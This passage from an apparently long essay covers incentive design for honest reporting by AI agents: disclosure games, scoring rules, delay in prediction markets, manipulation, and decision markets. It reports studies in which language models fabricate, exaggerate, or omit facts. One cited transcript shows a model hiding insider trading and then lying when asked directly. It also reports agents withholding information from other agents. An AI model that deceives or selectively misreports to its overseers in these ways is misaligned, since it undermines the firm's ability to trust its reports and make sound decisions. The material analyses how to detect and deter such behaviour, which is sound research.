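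Five models played both roles in every pairing, with 90 rounds per pairing at each size. The payoffs below are averages over both sizes, and the omission figures weight each fact by its importance to the sender.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Omitted, 12 facts | Omitted, 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 9% | 54% |
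| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 17% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 52% | 77% |

GPT-4.1 mini, the only model without reasoning, never stated a false value, but it left out more than half of what mattered. It would have scored perfectly on an audit for false statements alone. Kimi K2 Thinking fabricated checkable facts and exaggerated uncheckable ones. This worked with 12 facts, but with 24 the receivers caught it more often and Grok 4.1 Fast overtook it.

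Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good senders tend to be bad receivers, and vice versa. The evidence is thin because it covers only five models. Kimi and Gemini fit the pattern, but GPT-5 mini did reasonably well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. As a receiver, GPT-4.1 mini made estimates about as accurate as the others', but it lost because it spent at least twice as much on checks as any other model.

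The receivers hardly lowered their estimates of facts that senders left out. The researchers measured how far these estimates fell below the average each receiver should have expected beforehand. With 12 facts, the weighted gap was between 0.03 and 0.10, and with 24 facts it was within 0.02 of zero for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. This looks like the trusting behaviour that Jin and colleagues found in people. Full scepticism would also have been a mistake, because senders had no reason to mislead about some of the facts and may have left those out to save the cost of disclosing them.

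To see how checking changes behaviour, the researchers reran the game with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When they removed all checks and the cost of making claims, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When they showed the receiver the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared and Grok switched to leaving out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate without checks. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the version without checks changed two things, but the switch from lying to omission is what the theory predicts.

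Mahmud and colleagues also propose a way to help receivers without training them. For each round, they identified the receiver that had scored best against the same sender. They calculated how often these best receivers checked each claim and how much they spent, and put the figures into Grok's prompt along with a spending limit. Grok's payoff as a receiver rose by 0.8 percent with 12 facts and by 6.5 percent with 24. Against the sender that gave it the most trouble, its shortfall from the best receivers fell by 5 and 24 percent respectively. Most of the gain came from spending less on checks without losing accuracy, so the aid did little to help Grok interpret silence. The researchers also reused the senders' original messages, so no sender had a chance to exploit a receiver that checks less.

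### What does deter omission

The direct approach is to fine agents for omitting evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the release example with $p=0.75$, an expected fine of 0.10 for hiding a log lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.24. The expected fine has to reach 0.50 to end hiding altogether. If no agent hid anything, silence would mean only that an agent had no log, and the manager would respond to it with 0.50, so an agent with the worst possible log would gain 0.50 by hiding it. If audits catch one omission in ten, the actual fine must be 5 points.

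Such a fine requires proof that the agent had the evidence. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools under pressure, uses execution records for this. It counts a report as selective omission only if the agent left out a material item that someone had requested. It counts the omission as deception only if the record also shows that the agent had received the information before its first misleading statement.

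Logs of what an agent has seen help even without a fine. Reading all of them would take too much work, but the manager only needs a list of the tests that ran, as long as the test server keeps the list and the agent cannot edit it. If a test is on the list, $p$ is 1 and silence unravels; otherwise, the agent has no result to withhold. A second agent with the opposite stake can also reveal a hidden log if it has access.

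Another option is to require agents to answer specific questions, as in cross-examination in debate. "Did you run a stress test, and how many customers did it charge twice?" is harder for the launch agent to evade than "Is the app ready?" The agent has to disclose the failure, refuse to answer, or make a false statement and be subject to the fine for lying. The manager should treat a refusal like a hidden log. Requiring the agent to declare that it has reported everything it knows works in the same way, but only if someone can check the declaration. Milgrom's proof in effect assumes that the buyer can check it.

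An agent may lie even when asked directly. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, trades shares after a private tip about a merger and leaves the tip out of its report. When the manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it replies that it relied solely on public market data. The question turned an omission into a false statement, which a record of the agent's messages can disprove.

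The manager can also penalize missing items, for example by scoring a missing log as zero. Every agent with a log would then show it. But with $p=0.75$, a quarter of agents have no log, and scoring them at zero raises the manager's expected squared error from 0.037 to 0.083, the same as with no reports. In this example, no fixed response to silence does better than the equilibrium estimate of one third. Titova and Zhang mention several related results in which the receiver gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. A score of zero is therefore best kept for missing items that the agent is known to have or could easily obtain. If the launch agent can run the stress test in ten minutes, a missing log is a good reason to hold the release.

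## Paying for forecasts: why the order of reporting decides who holds back

A log is useful because the manager can check it, but much of what agents know does not come in that form. An agent that has read two thousand pages of test reports may have only a judgment that the app will probably fail. The manager can ask for that judgment as a probability, wait for the outcome and pay for accuracy, as under the quadratic rule for a single agent. With several agents, the firm wants one forecast that uses everything they know, without paying one agent for repeating what another has already reported.

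Hanson proposed a solution, the market scoring rule, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). The firm posts a starting forecast, and the agents take turns replacing it with their own. Once the outcome is known, the firm pays each agent the score of its forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. An agent that made the forecast worse owes the firm the difference, and an agent with nothing to add can leave it unchanged and earn zero. In this section the agents care only about these payments, not about what the firm decides.

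The examples below use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An agent that moves the forecast of an event from $p$ to $q$ earns

$$\log_2\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Moving the forecast from 50 to 80 percent earns 0.68 bits if the event happens and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. An agent that believes 80 percent expects to earn $0.8\times0.68-0.2\times1.32$, or about 0.28 bits. Because each agent's starting score is the previous agent's final score, the intermediate scores cancel, and the firm pays in total only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. If the first forecast is 50 percent, the total is never more than one bit, however many agents take part.

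### One turn or two

An agent with only one turn cannot change the previous forecast, so it can only maximize the score of its own. Because the scoring rule is proper, its best report is its true belief. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that when every agent has one turn, truthful reporting is best whatever the other agents do.

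An agent with two turns is still honest on the second, for the same reason. On the first, though, its report affects what the others report before its second turn. In the standard case, Alice reports first, then Bob, then Alice again.

Suppose an event is equally likely to happen or not, and Alice and Bob have each run a test that is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves that under the logarithmic score, an agent's expected payment equals the amount by which its information reduces the remaining uncertainty. The uncertainty of a forecast $p$, in bits, is its entropy, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 at 50 percent and 0.722 at 80 percent, so whoever reports first expects a payment of 0.278.

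Whoever reports second adds less. The two tests agree 68 percent of the time, and when they do, the forecast moves to 94 percent for the answer they share, leaving 0.323 bits of uncertainty. The other 32 percent of the time they cancel out and leave a full bit. The average is 0.539 bits, so the second report is worth $0.722-0.539$, or about 0.182. Alice earns 0.278 if she reports on her first turn and 0.182 if she waits until Bob has reported, so she reports at once.

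Now suppose the event happens only if two fair coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. The starting forecast is 25 percent, and its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If Alice reports first, the forecast moves to zero on tails and to 50 percent on heads. That leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so she earns 0.311. If she waits, Bob reports first. When his coin shows tails, no uncertainty is left and she earns nothing. When it shows heads, the forecast moves to 50 percent and her report removes the one remaining bit, so she earns 1. She therefore earns 0.5 on average by waiting, which is more than 0.311, so she withholds her information on her first turn.

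In both cases, if the final forecast uses everything both agents know, their combined expected earnings are fixed, at 0.46 bits with the two tests and 0.81 with the two coins. Alice therefore does best by leaving Bob as little as possible to earn. She reports first with the tests, because her report makes his less valuable, but holds back with the coins, because her report would make his more valuable.

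Alice can also mislead Bob instead of staying silent. Suppose that in the coin example forecasts must stay between 1 and 99 percent, and that Bob takes Alice's first report at face value. Alice sees tails and knows the event will not happen, but she raises the forecast to 50 percent as if she had seen heads. She loses 0.58 bits on that report. Half the time Bob has heads and raises the forecast to 99 percent, and she then earns 6.6 bits by correcting it. Her expected total is about 2.7 bits, compared with 0.4 for an honest first report. Bob would stop trusting her first reports if he expected this. In the example with two tests, if Alice reports the opposite of her result, she loses 0.11 bits on average even after correcting the forecast, because Bob earns a lot by improving her bad first report.

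Chen and colleagues studied such manipulation in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010). According to the summary in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017), Chen and colleagues found cases in which Alice gains by misleading Bob on her first turn. They also found a simple test for when she will be honest. Suppose Alice had only one turn and could take it before or after Bob. If she would always choose to go first, then honesty on her first turn is optimal when she has two.

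### Substitutes, complements and the cases in between

The two tests are informational substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other is known, while the two coins are complements, meaning that each is worth more. Under the logarithmic score, signals are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is fixed, like two separate noisy tests of the same fault, and complements if they are independent before anyone knows the outcome, like the coins. If the launch agent and the defect agent have each tested for the same fault, they should hurry to report. Suppose instead that double charges occur only when the app retries a payment and the bank accepts the retry. If each agent has checked one of these conditions, the agent with the later turn has a reason to wait.

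Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended this to any number of agents, any order of turns and any strictly proper score, meaning one for which the true belief is the only best report. Let $V(A)$ be the expected score of a forecast based on information $A$. Alice's information $A$ and Bob's information $B$ are strong substitutes if

$$V(A'\text{ and }B)-V(A')\;\ge\;V(A\text{ and }B)-V(A)$$

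for every partial disclosure $A'$ that Alice could make, including randomized ones, and if the same holds with the roles reversed. In words, the more Alice has revealed, the less Bob can add. Strong complements reverse the inequality. When it is strict for every disclosure that leaves something out, Chen and Waggoner's results are as follows:

- With strong substitutes, agents rush in every equilibrium. Each one reports honestly before the next agent's first turn.
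- With strong complements, agents delay in every equilibrium in which they also respond sensibly to unexpected moves. Each one reveals nothing until the agent whose last turn comes before its own has taken that turn.
- If the signals are not strong substitutes, some order of turns rules out an equilibrium in which everyone rushes. If they are not strong complements, some order rules out one in which everyone delays.

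The agents must share prior beliefs, and different combinations of signals must never lead to the same forecast, so that agents can work out each other's information from the forecasts. The examples above break the second condition because when Alice's and Bob's tests disagree, the forecast is 50 percent whichever of them got the yes. Kong and Schoenebeck's simpler proof covers these examples, but it assumes that agents reveal their information along with the forecast and may hide information but not mislead.

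Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the score. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 2 percent chance of happening and each agent's signal is right 80 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic score, these signals are substitutes. Under the quadratic score, the expected payment is about 0.0017 for the first report, 0.0041 for the second and 0.0062 for the third, after which it falls. One positive signal raises the forecast only to 7.5 percent, and the quadratic score pays little for movements close to zero. Three positive signals raise it to 57 percent. An agent that expects to be first would therefore wait under the quadratic score, even though it would hurry to report the same signal under the logarithmic score.

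So a firm that forecasts rare failures has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. But changing the score will not always help. Chen and Waggoner found, in quite general terms, that a designer cannot always find a score that turns a given set of signals into substitutes.

Much real evidence is neither a strong substitute nor a strong complement. Alice may then disclose part of what she knows on her first turn and keep the rest. Anunrojwong and colleagues treat this as a persuasion problem in which Alice chooses how much to reveal so that Bob's report leaves her the most to earn. They first let her commit to a disclosure rule that Bob knows in advance, then show that the best such rule is also part of an equilibrium, up to a negligible error, when she can't commit. They can compute this rule efficiently in special cases, such as when Alice's information can take only a few values and the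 score is smooth. They don't solve the general problem with two agents and three turns, so a designer can't expect to calculate what agents will hold back in a realistic case.

Agents may also keep learning between turns, as an AI agent does when it works through a set of files. Ban and colleagues study an expert whose information improves as the outcome approaches and who may revise its forecast at any time. If the news arrives as a random walk, in which no step can be predicted from earlier ones, the expert does best by telling the truth and updating whenever it learns something.

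They also show how this can fail. Suppose the true value is 100 and every signal is either 7 too high or 7 too low, but nobody knows the 100 or the 7. The public will receive the signal 107. The expert receives one signal before that and another afterwards, each equally likely to be 107 or 93. Anyone who sees both numbers can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert publishes its early signal, the public has a 50 percent chance of being able to work out the answer without further help. If the expert withholds that signal, it has a 75 percent chance of being able to announce the answer itself later.

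### Why delay need not spoil the final forecast

Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that strategic traders eventually combine their information if the question they are forecasting is "separable". Galanis states the condition and the result for the kind of market described here. A forecast is stuck if every agent's expectation equals it in every situation that still seems possible, even though the true answer differs between those situations. A question is separable if forecasts of it can never get stuck, whatever the agents' prior beliefs.

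Kong and Schoenebeck give an example of a question that is not separable. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin, and the event happens if exactly one coin lands heads. Each sees only one coin and honestly reports 50 percent. Neither has a reason to change the forecast, so it stays at 50 percent, although the two coins together would settle the question. With separable questions, some agent can always earn money by using its information to move a stuck forecast, so the forecast can't stay stuck in equilibrium. Ostrovsky's result holds for any strictly proper score and any starting forecast, but it assumes fully rational agents and unlimited rounds.

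This is consistent with the results on delay. The event that needs two heads is separable because it happens in only one of the four possible combinations, and Ostrovsky showed that all such events are separable. Alice still keeps quiet on her first turn. The forecast is right after her second turn, but a firm that has to decide after Bob's turn does not get her information. If Alice and Bob alternated for a hundred turns, Bob would go last and reveal nothing until then. The theorem covers where the forecast ends up if trading continues without limit, but not when the firm can rely on it.

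### Language models in a prediction market

Galanis tested whether language models reach the forecast the theory predicts. Three agents traded shares in whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A had exceeded 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false, and each agent knew one or two of them. Software set the share price by a logarithmic market scoring rule, so the price served as the shared forecast. All four versions of the question were separable, and honest trading would have brought the price to the right answer after each agent had taken one turn.

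The main experiment, in January 2026, used Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and two small open models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Twelve teams, eight of them using a single model, traded in 1,772 markets. Galanis varied the starting price, the number of rounds, whether agents could post comments, and whether he prompted them to maximize earnings in the current round or over all rounds. In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the right answer and how often within 0.1 of the wrong one.

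| Version | When the answer is yes | What is true | Right, January | Right, April | Wrong, January | Wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | All three | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | All three facts are true | Two | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | All three facts are true | All three | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | Exactly two facts are true | All three | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

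In the very hard version, each agent knew two of the three facts, and the agents had to learn from a price that did not move. An agent that sees two true facts puts the chance of yes at 50 percent, because the answer depends on the third. An agent that sees two false facts knows the answer is no. When the first agent sets the price at 0.5, it therefore shows the others that it did not see two false facts. If the second agent also leaves the price at 0.5, the third can work out that all three facts are true and that the answer is no. The April models rarely managed this. Two thirds of their very hard markets ended close to 0.5, compared with 38 percent in January, so the stronger models were less often confidently wrong but no more often right. These rates may not hold for the more capable models that have appeared since.

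The failures seem to have come mostly from agents' trouble drawing inferences from the price or turning their beliefs into trades, rather than from strategic withholding. In the three-round markets each agent had one turn, so it had no reason to hold anything back from its trade. If delay were the main problem, those markets should have done best, but in the January run they did slightly worse than markets where each agent had three turns. Their mean squared error was 0.39 versus 0.33 in the hard version, and 0.46 versus 0.44 in the very hard version.

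A transcript that Galanis reproduces shows the second kind of failure. An agent correctly put the chance of yes at 75 percent, then bought enough shares to push the price from 0.50 to about 0.995, which it described as still below its belief. The other agents could have inferred from a price of 0.75 that the agent's fact was true, but they could infer little about what it knew from a price near 1. A designer can avoid this mistake by asking agents for a probability and letting software make the trade.

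### Is a short public message a sign of hoarding?

Galanis looked for withholding by comparing the January agents' public comments with their private notes to their future selves. In markets that allowed comments, the notes averaged 84 words and the comments 40. The notes were longer on average in 99 percent of these markets. Galanis calls this gap information hoarding.

Length is weak evidence of that. The prompt asked for a brief explanation in both places, but the private note also served as the agent's memory, so the agent had reason to include calculations and plans that a public comment did not need. A five-word comment that states the agent's fact reveals more than a hundred words that leave it out. Galanis's measure of how closely the two texts match is similarly weak because it counts shared words.

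The content of the comments is better evidence. In the transcript, all three agents said profits were likely to be high, but none mentioned the fact it knew. The first agent wrote privately that "my information advantage should persist through the remaining rounds", which suggests it saw a benefit in withholding the fact. For the whole sample, Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. This is the right thing to measure, although the judge was also one of the models being tested. Withholding and lying were more common in the harder versions. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents the results of the first experiment, including that comments had made no difference to accuracy. The odds that a comment withheld or misstated a fact then more than doubled.

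Agents were most likely to withhold information or lie in round 1. The odds were 49 percent lower in round 3, 43 percent lower in round 6 and 39 percent lower in round 9, but only 8 to 19 percent lower in rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, but the approaching end of the game does not seem to fully explain this pattern. Openness also rose in round 6 of nine-round markets, where the agent that spoke in that round had another turn. The agents that traded first and second showed little or no extra openness on their own last turns.

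Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents reacted to the round number instead of planning ahead. But the third agent always took its turn in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could come from that agent's position. The prompt he reproduces gives only the length of its own market, which makes position at least as likely an explanation. Silence on a last turn doesn't show poor planning either, because an agent that will not trade again has nothing to gain or lose by revealing its fact. The openness in round 6 is harder to explain as good strategy, since the agent could still have lost money by it. Prompting agents to maximize earnings over all rounds also made no clear difference to what they revealed. A designer should therefore not count on these models to delay in the way the theory predicts, or to open up on their last turn.

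### Getting agents to report sooner

The simplest remedy for delay is to give each agent one turn and fix the order in advance. If agents can choose when to use their turn, those with complementary information will still wait. But under a fixed order, an agent that learns something after its turn cannot add it, and the agent that goes last may earn more for evidence of the same quality. The firm also has to make sure that no agent gets more than one turn, because two copies of a model that share their earnings amount to a single agent with two turns.

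If agents need several turns, the firm can close the market at a random time. In the coin example, waiting earns Alice 0.5 bits only if she gets her second turn. If the chance of closing before then exceeds 38 percent, she does better on average by reporting at once, which earns her 0.311 bits. Preventing the bluff requires a higher chance of closing. With forecasts limited to between 1 and 99 percent, it must be about 70 percent for an honest first report to earn more on average than a false one that Bob would believe. The firm also loses any evidence that agents have not yet reported when the market closes.

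A firm that can wait until every agent is ready can collect sealed reports at the same time. In a design by Schoenebeck and colleagues, software combines the reports and pays each agent as if it had reported last, for the difference between the forecast with and without its report. No agent can gain by waiting or by influencing another's report, and each does best to be truthful if the others are. The proof assumes that the agents' signals are equal in quality and independent given the outcome.

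Paying each agent as if it had reported last changes the total cost. In the example with two tests, each agent expects 0.182 bits, for a total of 0.36 bits instead of the 0.46 that a sequential market would pay. Complementary evidence costs more to collect this way. With the two coins, each agent would expect 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit instead of 0.81.

When the firm needs a usable forecast throughout, it can pay for early information directly. Schoenebeck and colleagues allow each agent one report, at a time of its choosing, and pay agent $i$

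$$\int_0^\infty \big[S(p(t),x)-S(p_{-i}(t),x)\big]\,h(t)\,dt.$$

Here $S$ is the score, $x$ is the outcome, $p(t)$ is the forecast at time $t$, $p_{-i}(t)$ is what the forecast would have been without agent $i$'s report, and $h(t)$ is how much the firm values accuracy at that time. Their proof makes the same assumptions about the signals. The coin example shows why the payment removes the reason to wait. Suppose accuracy matters equally for ten hours and Bob reports after five. If Alice reports at once, she earns 0.311 an hour until Bob's report and 0.5 an hour after it, about 4.1 in total. If she waits for Bob, she earns 0.5 an hour for only the last five hours, or 2.5 in total.

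This payment also avoids a waste that an ordinary market can cause. When several agents can find the same fact, the market pays only the first to report it, so they all spend effort on being first. In one of Schoenebeck and colleagues' examples, this effort costs as much as the information is worth. AI agents would waste computing time trying to beat each other by a few seconds.

None of these payments would have helped much in Galanis's very hard markets, where agents failed even with a single turn each. In those markets, the firm should ask for the facts and let software work out the forecast, since the three facts together settle the answer. The same applies when an event happens only if exactly one of two coins lands heads. Alice's and Bob's honest probabilities are both 50 percent and useless to the firm, but if each is paid as if it reported last, each can earn a full bit by stating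 what its coin shows.

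## When agents care about the decision that their reports will shape

An agent that earns points only for its forecasts may delay them, but it doesn't care what the firm does with them. The launch agent also earns a bonus if the app ships, so it cares about the decision. Suppose the manager wants to ship only if the bank is likely to finish a system upgrade by Friday. The manager asks the agent for the probability and ships if the answer is at least 0.50. The firm will find out whether the bank finished on time even if it holds the release, so it can always score the forecast. It uses the quadratic rule, scaled so that the agent loses $100(r-x)^2$ points for a report $r$ and an outcome $x$.

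### What a lie costs

The agent believes the probability is 0.40. If it reports 0.40, its expected charge is 24 points and the manager holds the release. If it reports 0.50, its expected charge is 25 points and the app ships. Lying adds 1 point to the expected charge, so the agent gains by lying if its bonus is larger than that.

More generally, let $\tau$ be the manager's threshold, $p$ the agent's belief, $B$ its bonus and $K$ the scale of the charge, which is 100 here. The smallest lie that works is to report $\tau$, so an agent with a belief below the threshold lies when

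$$B>K(\tau-p)^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau-p<\sqrt{B/K}.$$

With a bonus of 10 points, the agent lies whenever its belief is between 0.18 and 0.50. The firm can prevent the lie by raising the scale $K$ to at least $B/(\tau-p)^2$, which is 1,000 for an agent that believes 0.40 but 100,000 for one that believes 0.49. No scale is large enough for every belief below the threshold, because an agent just below it loses almost no points by lying. But the lies that remain do the least harm, since at 0.49 the manager hardly cares whether the app ships. A firm that can tolerate lies from agents within 0.05 of the threshold needs a scale of 4,000.

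A manager who knows the bonus can more easily correct for it by demanding a higher number. Suppose the bonus is 4 points, the scale is 100, and the manager ships only when the agent reports at least 0.70. An agent that believes 0.50 would lose 4 points by reporting 0.70 and gain 4 from the bonus, so exaggerating is worthwhile only for agents with higher beliefs. The manager then makes the right decision every time, even though every agent with a belief between 0.50 and 0.70 reports 0.70.

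### Compensating the agent for the decision

If the manager needs the true probability as well as the right decision, the firm has to remove the stake. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out how to do this with a payment he calls a compensation rule. The firm pays the agent a proper score and subtracts whatever the agent gains from the decision that its report leads to:

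$$C(r,x)=S(r,x)-b(d(r),x).$$

Here $S$ is the score, $d(r)$ is the decision that follows from the report, and $b$ is the agent's benefit from that decision if the outcome is $x$. The payment subtracts the $b$ that the agent gets from the decision, so the agent is left with only the score, and honesty is best. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form.

When the firm itself pays the bonus, the rule amounts to cancelling it. The rule is more useful when the stake comes from elsewhere, such as a contractor who employs the agent and profits from the launch. But an agent that faces a deduction may prefer to say nothing, especially if it expects the manager to ship without its advice. To prevent this, the firm can pay the agent 10 points when the release is held instead of deducting 10 when it ships. The firm must also add 25 points to cover the largest expected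 charge for an honest forecast. The agent then does at least as well by reporting as it would if the manager shipped without its report.

This works even if the agent does not know the manager's threshold, because the firm can announce the score and promise to settle the compensation after the decision. Keeping the threshold secret without compensating the agent is less effective. It makes the agent less sure which lie will work, but an agent with a good guess will still lie.

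Compensation is hard to get right because the designer must know the agent's benefit from every decision under every outcome. Suppose the firm compensates for a benefit of 10 points when the true benefit is 14. The agent still has a stake of 4 points, so it lies when its belief is up to 0.20 below the threshold. If the true benefit is 6, the firm has overcompensated, and the agent will understate beliefs of up to 0.70 to stop the launch.

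Boutilier gives a general limit on what the agent can gain by lying. The limit is $2\delta$ if the designer knows each benefit to within a range of width $\delta$. It falls to $\delta$ if the designer uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, because the errors can then no longer add up. With a smooth score like the quadratic one, the distance between the report and the truth grows with the square root of $\delta$, so quadrupling $\delta$ allows lies twice as big. He also suggests making the score most sensitive near the thresholds, since a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

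When there are several agents, each one with a stake needs its own compensation, whereas an ordinary market scoring rule pays only for the total improvement in the forecast. Boutilier concludes that the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, even if they all want the same thing. For AI agents, points offset a stake only if the agent gives both the same weight. That is plausible when both enter the same training reward, but much less certain when the stake is only stated in the prompt.

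### When the firm sees the result of only one option

The firm could score the forecast about the bank no matter what it decided, but often a firm learns only how the option it chose turned out. Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices. Agents forecast the result of each option, the firm picks the option with the best forecast, and it scores only the forecasts for that option. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this design gives even an agent with no stake in the decision a reason to lie.

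Suppose the firm must choose between payment systems A and B. The current forecast gives a launch with A a 0.75 chance of success and a launch with B a 0.25 chance. The last agent to report believes the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. Under the quadratic score, an agent that corrects a forecast expects to earn the square of the correction. If it reports honestly, the firm picks A and the agent expects to earn $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. If it reports 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, the firm picks B and the agent expects to earn $0.50^2$, or 0.25, a hundred times as much. The false forecast for A does not lower the agent's score, because nobody will ever see how A would have done.

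The agent can even profit by steering the firm into an investment that the agent knows is bad. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company whose current forecasts give solar energy a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert lowers the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar and the expert is rewarded for correctly lowering the solar forecast.

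A cleverer score does not solve this as long as the firm never picks some option. Two agents that disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any report they could make, so no payment can give both a strict reason to be honest. The remedy is to give every option some chance and divide the score by that chance. If the firm picks option $a$ with probability $d_a$, and the agent's correction of that forecast is worth $g_a$ in expectation, the agent expects

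$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{g_a}{d_a}=\sum_a g_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing them. Suppose the firm picks the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other option 10 percent. The agent now expects 0.2525 if it reports honestly on both systems and 0.2425 if it reports 0.70 for A.

One drawback is that the firm must sometimes pick the option it believes is worse. In this example, picking B a tenth of the time lowers the average chance of success only from 0.80 to 0.795. If B had a 0.05 chance of success, the average would fall to 0.725. A firm cannot use this method if one of the options is too dangerous to take.

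The payments also become large when an option is unlikely to be selected. Correcting B's forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the agent's quadratic score by 0.5 if the launch succeeds and lowers it by 0.5 if the launch fails. When B has a 10 percent chance of selection, the agent wins or loses 5. At 1 percent, it wins or loses 50. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that the firm's worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest selection probability approaches zero. Agents also have to be able to pay when they lose. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) have agents buy securities in advance, so that the purchase price covers their largest possible loss.

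One way for the firm to always take the best option is to ask a single agent for a recommendation instead of forecasts. If the agent gets 10 points when the system it recommends succeeds, it expects 8 points from recommending A and 7.5 from recommending B, so it recommends A. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that recommendations work for a broad class of goals, including maximizing expected value. But the firm does not learn the probabilities, and a stake in B of just over half a point would lead the agent to recommend B.

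The firm can also score forecasts of something it will observe whichever option it chooses, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes. For the payment systems, this could be a stress test that the firm runs on both A and B after the agents report. An agent then gains nothing by influencing the choice. But the forecasts are only as useful as the test, and agents have no reason to mention problems it won't detect.

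### Outsiders who want to move the forecast

When a firm or government acts on a public forecast, people with a stake in the action may trade just to move the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that such trading can improve the forecast. Their model adds a trader who wants the price to be close to some target that the other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on the price, because the others expect the push and offset it. Uncertainty about the target makes the manipulator's trades harder to predict, which raises the profit that informed traders can make by correcting the price, so they contribute more information. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post, Hanson compares manipulators to noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth.

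Some experimental evidence supports this. In a laboratory market run by Hanson and colleagues, half the traders earned extra if prices were high. They tried to raise prices, but the other traders compensated by accepting lower prices, and accuracy did not suffer. Outside the laboratory, a German party emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin election asking them to buy its contracts, which temporarily moved the price.

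*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) studies a case closer to a small group of AI agents. Alice reports first and Bob second, under the logarithmic score, and Alice also gains from a high final forecast. Alice has evidence that nobody else has, so no informed trader can correct for her manipulation.

In the earlier example of two tests, each right 80 percent of the time, suppose Alice also receives an outside payment, in bits, of four times the final forecast. If her test was negative, she believes the probability is 0.20. Reporting 0.80 instead lowers her expected score by 1.2 bits, but if Bob believes her, it raises the final forecast by 0.44 on average and her outside payment by 1.76 bits. Bob therefore can't assume that a report of 0.80 reflects her belief.

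Alice can still convince Bob by reporting a higher probability. If she reported 0.88 after a negative test, she would lose about 1.76 bits, which is everything she could gain from the report, but after a positive test she loses only 0.04 bits. So in one equilibrium, Alice reports 0.88 after a positive test and 0.20 after a negative one, and Bob knows which result she saw. This works for the same reason as the manager's higher bar of 0.70.

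Chen, Gao and colleagues identify two ways the information can be lost. Alice may gain more from convincing others that her news is good when it is actually bad, so she would be willing to fake any report she would make with good news. Even when a convincing report exists, there are other equilibria in which she reports the same number whatever she saw.

Information is also lost if Bob is unsure whether Alice has a stake. If Alice has no stake and her test is positive, she reports 0.80. If she has a stake and her test is negative, she loses 1.2 bits by making the same report, which is less than she stands to gain. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that full sharing is then impossible whenever the stake is large enough to make copying the report profitable.

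Uncertainty about the manipulator therefore helps in Hanson and Oprea's model but hurts in this one. The effect depends on who holds the evidence. A public market with many informed traders can probably tolerate manipulators, and may benefit from them. When a few agents have each read files that the others haven't, the designer should tell every agent the others' stakes.

### Committees that talk before they vote

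Some firms let agents discuss their evidence and then vote. Claims carry no penalty in these discussions, so agents can't make them convincing by risking a loss. The voting rule also affects what agents say.

Suppose three agents have each run one test of the app, and each can report any result, true or not. The launch agent wants to release the app if at least one test passed. The two cautious agents want to release it only if all three passed. The firm requires a unanimous vote to release, and the launch agent's test has failed.

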